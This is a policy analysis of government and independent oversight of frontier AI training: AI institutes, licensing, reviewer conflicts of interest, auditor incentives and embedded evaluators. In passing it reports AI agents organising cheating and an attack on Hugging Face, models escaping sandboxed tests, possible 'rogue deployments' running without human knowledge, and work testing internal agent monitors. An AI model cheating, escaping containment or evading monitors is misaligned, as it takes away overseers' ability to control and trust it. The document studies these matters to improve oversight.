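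Both institutes also belong to departments with other aims. The British department's annual report covers UK AISI's work alongside new zones for AI data centres and a unit with up to £500 million to build up national AI companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, which lets the institute put its views to the top of government. But the ministers who receive its warnings have also promised growth from the AI industry.

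CAISI's own job includes promoting the American AI industry. Its mandate is to be the industry's main point of contact in government, to help secure American dominance of international standards, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing it. CAISI does not license anything, so its conflict does less damage now than it would if the institute could approve training runs.

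Both governments changed their institute's emphasis in 2025. In February, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the United States also dropped "Safety", and the commerce secretary presented the new centre, CAISI, as a way to support innovation. CAISI's mandate to focus on "demonstrable risks" could make it a worse reviewer of dangerous training, because much of the danger in a training plan cannot be demonstrated until somebody has trained the model. Narrowing the work to security does not in itself have this effect.

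CAISI's lack of publications is more worrying. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. The reason is not public, but it could be political pressure, a small staff without a permanent director, or a move to classified work.

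### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It covers internal evaluations, outside audits and oversight by the companies' boards. The companies agreed to use "independent auditors" to check whether their systems work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

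The accord left CAISI without a clear role. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies are encouraged to build their own evaluation systems or hire outside firms. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises. CAISI could check, since it already tests their models, but it would need permission to report a company that broke its promises.

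A few days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials with 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It is also reviewing how companies report hacks and other incidents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI.

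CAISI's line of command has already shifted informally. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently asked to report to a White House office (also published by PBS News as *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence, which it lacks.

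If a well-funded CAISI learned that a run was dangerous, it could directly warn the people with the most power to act. But informal reporting leaves little record, so nobody outside would know whether the White House had received the warning and dismissed it. A formal order naming the office CAISI reports to, and requiring CAISI to publish its main findings within a fixed time, would keep most of the benefit of direct access and make interference easier to detect.

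### Compelled access: the EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's reviewer, the AI Office within the European Commission, has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a software connection or its source code, and ask the Commission to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

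The Act also comes closer than any British or American arrangement to giving a public body early notice. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Developers plan their computing in advance, so some notices should arrive before training ends and perhaps before it begins. But the provider does not have to wait for a reply, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Office could learn of a planned run and still be unable to stop it.

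The Office has fewer specialists than its powers might suggest. It has reported more than 125 staff, roughly as many as UK AISI has in technical roles alone, but that total includes lawyers, economists and policy officials. Only one of its units is devoted to AI safety, while others promote European AI, so the Office has mixed aims, as the British department does. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to dangers.

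Legal power can make up for some of this. The Office can act against a company that refuses to cooperate, such as Meta, which declined to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act but is still bound by the Act. It can also require a developer to produce evidence that the Office's own staff could not have generated. But the Office still needs people who know which documents to demand and notice when a developer has avoided a question, because a developer could comply fully with a vague request and reveal very little.

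The AI Office's powers are only a few months old, so there is not yet a record to show whether they outweigh its shortage of specialists. A useful test would be to give the AI Office and UK AISI the same model and compare the serious problems each finds. If the Office found fewer despite its right to demand more from developers, the shortage of specialists would be the likely reason.

### Should the tester also decide?

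A government that wanted to license training runs could give the power to the institute that tests the models or to a separate body. The argument for separating licensing from testing is mainly about candour.

1. A tester learns a great deal from what a developer shows willingly, such as models without safeguards and failures that nobody outside the company has heard about.
2. A developer will show less to someone who can refuse it a licence.
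3. A tester who sees less will miss more dangers.
4. Therefore the tester should not also be the licensing authority.

The first premise fits the institutes' experience, since developers give them models with the safeguards removed. The second is plausible but hard to measure. A law that compels disclosure only partly solves the problem, because officials cannot easily demand a report on a failure that nobody has written down.

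If the tester passes everything it learns to a separate licensing body, developers have as much reason to withhold information as they would if one body did both jobs, unless the law limits how the evidence can be used. But if the tester keeps some of it confidential, the licensing body decides without the best evidence.

American aviation has such a compromise in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can compel evidence but cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Courts may not use its conclusions in a claim for damages, so companies have less to fear from answering honestly. The transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board addresses to the department. A tester can therefore have compulsory access without the power to decide, although people often treat the two as a single question.

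The argument for joining testing and licensing is that the body that finds flaws could also require developers to fix them. Suppose a tester that cannot require repairs finds 80% of the serious flaws in training plans, and developers fix 70% of those, or 56% of the total. A licensing body might meet more resistance and find only 60%, but it could insist that developers fix them all. The gap would be much larger for flaws that are expensive to repair. If developers voluntarily fixed only 30% of the expensive flaws the tester found, they would fix 24% of all such flaws, compared with 60% under the licensing body.

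OpenAI continued its evaluations in July 2026 despite warning signs from its own staff, which somewhat supports this argument. An outside institute with the same information could have advised a pause, but the executives could have ignored that advice too.

A combined body would also save time, because the people who had spent weeks inside the sandbox would not have to explain it to a second set of officials, who might misunderstand the report or rely on its summary.

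Giving a government AI institute the power to refuse licences would expose it to pressure that a testing laboratory can partly avoid. The 2026 order gives officials a limited role in choosing which firms get early access, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over how the department could use Claude. An institute whose director the administration can dismiss within days would find it hard to resist a request to approve a favoured company's training run or delay a rival's.

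A combined body would also have to judge its own past decisions. If a model escaped during a run that the institute had approved, the staff would have a reason to conclude that nobody could have foreseen it. WHO avoided a similar difficulty in 2010 by appointing a separate group to review the smallpox research.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would override the states' AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single national tester would spare companies from having to satisfy several state governments. The public would be worse off if the states lost their laws while CAISI still had to ask companies for access.

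The better design is probably to give the institute a legal right to inspect the plan, the sandbox and the monitoring before a large run, but leave the decision to a separate authority. That authority would have to publish a reply to the institute's findings before the run could start. UK AISI already has many of the people it would need to begin such inspections. CAISI would first need a permanent director, a much larger budget and permission to publish.

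## Reviewers recruited from AI companies: shares, past employers and recusal

An AI institute that began inspecting training plans would probably have to hire many of its inspectors from the companies it inspects. Paul Christiano's career shows how awkward this can be. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute that later became CAISI. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, while remaining an adviser to CAISI.

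### What Christiano has to stay out of

The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement of the appointment that, as a government adviser, Christiano will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

The promise about OpenAI keeps him from acting as the government's judge of a company he helps to oversee. Staying out of the other evaluations protects OpenAI's competitors, which lend CAISI unreleased models and would have good reason to stop if a director of OpenAI's foundation could read the results. It also prevents accusations that he tests rivals' models more harshly than OpenAI's.

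Christiano's recusal keeps him from the work he knows best, which is also most of what CAISI does. CAISI originally hired him to design and run tests of frontier models, and NIST (2024) also expected him to advise on how to make those models safer. He had earlier launched a leading programme of outside evaluations, which is now part of METR. The footnote leaves open whether he may still help design a test that CAISI will later use on every company's models. Doing so would let him influence how CAISI tests OpenAI's models, but barring him from it would leave him little to do.

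Even if he recuses himself, he also probably knows from his two years at the institute what it looks for and where some rivals' models are weak. The footnote covers only his government job, so it does not settle whether he will recuse himself when OpenAI's committee discusses a CAISI finding. His colleagues at CAISI still have to evaluate the models of a company he helps to oversee, and they may find that uncomfortable even if he never mentions it.

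OpenAI's committee needed an alignment researcher and gained one. But such researchers are scarce, and in this case a public body lost some of its expertise to a private company's overseers.

### The objections in 2024

In March 2024, before Christiano's government appointment was official, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported, citing two anonymous sources, that staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They feared for the institute's objectivity because of his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and with longtermism, which gives priority to the long-term future. One source also said that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process. VentureBeat did not say whether either source worked at NIST, and it is unclear whether anyone resigned.

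Neither complaint was about OpenAI. Ars Technica reported that critics thought worrying about killer AI would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. If Christiano was biased toward that worry, he would have an intellectual conflict of interest, and recusal would be a poor remedy because the conflict would arise in almost every case.

Christiano's defenders mostly cited his ability. Officials replied that the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer", according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for several tasks the president had given the institute, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Kaushik also understood why scientists used to well-grounded measurement were uneasy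 about testing for hypothetical risks.

These replies do not fully answer the objection, because someone can be both highly qualified and committed to a conclusion. Some risks that sounded hypothetical in 2024 have since materialised, which makes Christiano's outlook look less like a bias, but a reviewer who was right about one danger can still exaggerate another.

His views also make him unlikely to defend his old employer uncritically. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He wants outsiders to judge developers by "externally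 verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee should not reassure anyone until outsiders can check its decisions.

### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Christiano went from industry into government. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly did the same, but the Commerce Department dropped him as director of CAISI within days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports only that the department selected someone else while he was still completing the formalities of joining.

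If the Post's account is right, the White House treated past employment at Anthropic as a disqualification while the government was in dispute with the company. Recusal from Anthropic's cases would have dealt with any legitimate worry about favouritism, although a director who also had to stay out of OpenAI's cases would have missed much of the institute's work.

Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on emerging technology, took a job at OpenAI in June 2026, as Page (2026) reported in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. OpenAI made him head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. A move like this does not show that an adviser's earlier advice favoured the company.

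People suspect that movement between AI companies and review bodies biases reviewers in three ways. A reviewer may be lenient towards a past employer out of loyalty. She may also be reluctant to offend any company that might hire her later, probably more so as her term nears its end. If she spent years at a developer, she may have come to regard a certain level of risk as normal, which would affect how she judges every company.

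With enough past decisions, an investigator could partly separate these effects. A reviewer who is loyal to her old company should be unusually lenient towards it, and one who is looking for her next job should become more lenient shortly before she leaves the review body. If reviewers from industry approve more plans than their colleagues do, whichever company submits them, a shared outlook is the more likely explanation.

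### Does the hope of a job make regulators lenient?

No public body has reviewed enough training plans for such a comparison, but economists have made similar ones elsewhere. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US patent office. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. This leniency led the office to issue lower-quality patents, as measured by how often others cited them, which counts against the innocent explanation that examiners recognised good work and then joined the firms that produced it.

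Credit rating analysts behave similarly. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Analysts who were about to join a firm they rated had inflated its ratings, but the study found no sign that they had inflated the ratings of other firms.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, mostly show the opposite pattern. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyers later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC. Winning difficult cases shows future employers what a lawyer can do. However, the researchers found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

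Bank regulators may also benefit from being strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly hired regulators to reward them for leniency, departures should have fallen at such times. Banks may instead have been hiring people who understood the rules because breaking them had become riskier.

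Evidence from drug regulation mainly shows how often reviewers move to industry. Bien and Prasad (2016, BMJ) traced FDA medical reviewers who had worked on drugs for cancer and blood disorders. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Bien and Prasad did not test whether the prospect of such work had changed any decision.

A potential future employer therefore seems to encourage reviewers to be strict when it is looking for proof of skill, and lenient when it gains directly from their decision. AI developers are in both positions. A government tester who breaks a new model's safeguards shows a skill that developers hire for, so she has a career reason to look hard for flaws. But a reviewer who stops a training run costs a possible employer money. Reviewers may therefore be least tempted to be lenient when they are looking for problems, and most tempted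 when they have to decide whether a problem is serious enough to stop the run.

### What shares are worth to a reviewer

AI companies pay many employees partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights. Employees earn it in stages over several years, a process called vesting. An employee who leaves keeps the equity that has vested but normally loses the rest.

Suppose a reviewer still owns 0.001% of a company valued at $1.4 trillion, a holding worth $14 million. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* mentioned a lower valuation, in the $1 trillion range, for OpenAI and Anthropic if they sold shares to the public. If refusing a training run lowered the company's value by 1%, she would lose $140,000, most of a year's pay for a senior federal employee. If she were reviewing a competitor's plan, a refusal might raise the value of her shares, so the same holding could make her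 too strict.

Unvested equity is a problem mainly when a company lends an employee to a review body and expects her back, because someone who has left for good has already lost it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could end humanity, two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His warning is more credible because leaving cost him money, but having no shares to protect would not make him an impartial reviewer of Anthropic's next plan, since he has taken a very public position.

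Vested shares can be hard to sell. A private company may restrict who can buy them, and employees often have to wait for a sale the company organises. Even after a company lists on a stock exchange, employees usually have to hold their shares for some months. An ethics official could therefore order a reviewer to sell shares she cannot sell.

Companies have also used equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from these promises. A reviewer still bound by such a promise could not safely publish a critical report, so a review body should ask candidates for a written release from any they have signed.

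Neither the foundation's announcement nor Christiano's statement mentions whether he still has any equity from his years at OpenAI.

### American rules on selling and waiting

Federal law on financial conflicts of interest would normally bar a government reviewer from a company's case if she held $14 million of its shares. A regulation exempts holdings of up to $15,000 in a publicly traded company.

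Selling the shares ends this conflict but triggers an immediate tax bill. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on a $14 million gain would be about $3.3 million. Full-time officials who have to sell can get a certificate that postpones the tax if they reinvest the money in government bonds or broad investment funds. The part-time "special government employees" who fill most seats on expert panels are not eligible for this certificate.

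Cooling-off rules make people wait before they deal with a former employer or agency. A federal employee must normally stay out of cases involving a former employer for a year, unless her agency authorises her to take part. The period is two years if the employer gave her an exceptional payment of more than $10,000 because she was joining the government. A company that let a departing employee keep unvested shares as a favour could therefore lengthen her recusal and make her less useful as a reviewer.

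The rules are looser for people leaving government. A reviewer may go to work for a company she has reviewed, but she may never represent it before the government on a specific case in which she took a substantial part. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving. A former reviewer can generally still help the company prepare its next training plan behind the scenes. These rules don't cover people who review training plans for private bodies.

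### A nine-member panel with four company members

Suppose a panel has nine members, four of whom each work for a different AI company. The other five have no ties to any developer and include a security engineer and a statistician, but none of them has worked on frontier training. The panel needs five members present to decide.

The plan contains an error in how training will reward the model. Each of the four company members has a 40% chance of noticing the error, and each of the five others has a 10% chance, independently of one another. If everybody takes part, the chance that someone notices is 1 − 0.6⁴ × 0.9⁵, or 92%.

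| Who withdraws | Members left | Members with frontier experience | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 4 | 92% |
| One company member | 8 | 3 | 87% |
| All four company members | 5 | 0 | 41% |

When the panel reviews a company's plan, that company's employee has to withdraw, which weakens the panel only slightly. But the other three reviewers from AI companies work for its rivals and would benefit from a delay, and the company will not want them to read its training methods. If they withdraw too, the chance of finding the error falls by more than half.

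All four also have to withdraw if a decision would affect every company in the same way. For example, if a plan depends on a training method that all the companies use, refusing it would threaten the companies' next runs, so the four would share an interest in approving it. The panel could then no longer rely on rivals to criticise one another.

The five remaining members are exactly a quorum, so the panel cannot meet if one of them is ill. If approval needs a majority of all nine seats, all five must vote for the run. If it needs only a majority of those present, three people can approve it. Under the NSABB's quorum rule, which does not count recused members, three of the five could hold the meeting, and two votes would be enough.

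Before they withdraw, company members could answer written questions about the method on the record. This would recover some of their knowledge, though the remaining members might not know what to ask. Replacing one of the five with an experienced person who has no remaining stake in any developer would raise the chance of finding the error from 41% to 61%, even after all the company members had withdrawn. Two such people would raise it to 74%.

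### Finding people with experience and no stake

Divestment is the most direct way to create such reviewers, but it can be expensive for them. If the company doubled in value after the sale, the reviewer in the earlier example would have given up another $14 million for a government salary. Many candidates would refuse, and those who accepted might already be unusually wealthy, or be unusually worried about AI.

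Giving shares away avoids personal profit, but a reviewer who owns none can still have other ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety work, moved a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). The charity still gains if Anthropic does well, and so may the researchers it pays. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that a United Nations panel similarly had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

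Semafor reported that senior Trump administration officials had discussed having the government take equity in major AI companies but had not decided whether to do it. If the government did, federal reviewers would work for a shareholder in those companies even after selling all their own shares.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the reviewer's investments without telling her what they are. This works well for a varied portfolio that the trustee can soon replace, but it does little for a single block of AI shares, because the reviewer knows what she put in and the trustee may be unable to sell it. Federal rules therefore treat the original shares as a conflict until the trustee has disposed of them.

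Higher pay would attract more candidates and make a later job at a developer less tempting. But it could not match the equity a leading company offers, and it would soon exhaust a budget as small as CAISI's.

Reviewers can also come from universities, like Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee. A professor has a career to return to that does not depend on a developer's approval. American agencies can borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have hired AI experts this way. But academics may consult for a developer, rely on one for computing power or hope their students will get jobs there. Most have also never trained a frontier model, so they cannot fully replace people who have.

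Fixed terms protect reviewers from dismissal, at least where the terms are legally enforceable. A single long term also removes the need to please whoever decides on reappointment. But members will still need another job afterwards, and the patent evidence suggests that this is the greater danger when developers are hiring. The review body could pay departing members for a further year in return for not working for any company they had reviewed. If nine full-time members served three-year terms, three would leave each year on average, and at $200,000 each the payments would cost $600,000 a year. Six-year terms would halve the cost, but members' knowledge of frontier training would be more out of date by the time they left.

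The most useful way to spend money on the nine-member panel would be to hire two people who have already left the industry and sold their shares, and to give them long terms and a paid year afterwards. They could keep working on the cases from which all four company employees must recuse themselves.

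## Outside auditors and mixed panels: who appoints and who pays

A reviewer who has never worked in the industry and owns no shares can still favour a company that picked her, pays her and may hire her again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment in India, in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of the factories they studied (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

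### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order in the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who measures its air and water pollution in three seasons and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

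The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
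- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a reading below the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings), mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

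Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's work under the two systems, so the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor. An auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency if factories choose their own auditors, even with some checks.

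### What carries over to AI

The payment method is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and someone other than the developers could assign the evaluators. A 1% fee on a $500 million training run would raise $5 million, enough for 12 reviewers at $400,000 each. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who leads the nonprofit auditing group AVERI, has mentioned pooled industry funding as an option. For now, AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of the developers' models.

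Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year, because only a few organisations can assess a frontier model. Choosing at random among even three qualified evaluators would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

Repeating the measurements is the hardest part. The engineers in Gujarat tested for the same chemicals at the same outlets with the same methods. No comparable test can measure whether a model would work against its developer, so two competent teams could honestly disagree. Paying the first team a bonus for matching the second might then reward conformity instead of accuracy. Re-checks would work better for concrete claims, such as whether a model can get out of a particular sandbox.

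There are also far fewer AI evaluations to check. If inspectors re-check a fifth of all reports, someone who files ten false ones has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but someone who files two has only a 36% chance. An AI scheme would need to re-check a much larger share.

The experiment also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories. When an American AI developer receives an honest report, no regulator has similar power to act on it. And the auditors in Gujarat measured pollution that already existed, whereas the reviewer of a training plan has to forecast what a model will do.

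### Four private evaluators

METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Irregular are among the best-known outside organisations that test frontier models or the safeguards around them. Their finances differ considerably. METR lists foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses the companies' models free of charge. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it would have the money to keep operating after a dispute with a developer.

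Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that can't be trusted, relies mainly on charitable grants. Apollo Research also started with charitable money, in 2023. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, announced $80 million from investors in 2025 and sells its services to AI developers, so its position is closest to that of the Gujarat auditors.

All four work by invitation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as independent testers and said that outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. Developers have also controlled what evaluators may publish. METR (2026) disclosed that its post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

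Companies' approval rights haven't kept every unwelcome finding from being published. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. But readers can't tell what an evaluator left out of a report that the company had to approve.

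### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best public example of what outsiders can find out under conditions a company sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood and was under contract to METR.

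The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they could not search the company's systems themselves. They interviewed nine researchers and asked for data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied about 1,300. To test whether these were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity.

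The extra visits mattered because the investigators learned only on the third that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the cheating. A report written after the first two days would have relied on a sample chosen by the company and misdescribed PHASEONE's role.

The investigators' main tool was not independent. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the events under investigation. They found no case of it lying to them but could not rule this out.

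OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the company's safeguards were effective, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim, which concerns the wider pattern that the investigators had agreed not to examine.

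OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether it had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they wrote that it had not. Other reviewers could easily do the same.

The investigators took no fee, but they still felt some of the pressure that the Gujarat auditors were under. They write that METR relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Unlike a common fund, a legal right of entry would remove this pressure, because the evaluator would no longer need the company's goodwill to return.

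### Evaluators' own mistakes

An outside evaluator often has to test a model with its safeguards switched off, so the evaluator's own sandbox must be reliable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 from cyber tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic had run the misconfigured tests with Irregular, which specialises in such testing. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside partners had identified incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a test.

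These failures show that skill at attacking systems does not guarantee skill at containing an attacker. Someone other than the evaluator should therefore check the plan for a dangerous test, just as someone should check a developer's training plan. The failures do not show that outside evaluators are worse than developers, whose own sandboxes failed that summer. A developer that supplies the model also shares responsibility for how a partner tests it. The evaluators' ordinary security matters too. METR said in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

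### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping that promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

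Anthropic compares this arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic also encourages its staff to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. This should help information flow, but it could also weaken the team's independence, as happened with the bank supervisor in Kwak's anecdote, who had come to regard himself as one of the bankers.

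According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should be both a company's business partner and its evaluator. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but a harsh report could also put its other business with Anthropic at risk.

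OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table sets their tasks beside those of two of Anthropic's evaluators.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Cannot normally see model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
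| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run so far | Covers one run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Four months, mostly with pre-approved staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

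The OpenAI arrangements are useful, but they fall short of employee-like access. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Goodfire's position is unusual because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

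Several of these evaluators will see a good deal of how models are trained. METR will study saved copies of the model from OpenAI's largest run, and Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control. Their findings could improve the next training plan, and an evaluator embedded at Anthropic might read such a plan in advance. But neither company has said that a run must wait for an outsider's approval, so none of this is binding review before training starts.

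By December 2026, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR and Redwood had also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's four embedded assessments had barely begun, and Apollo's should last until about March 2027.

### The accord and the state bills

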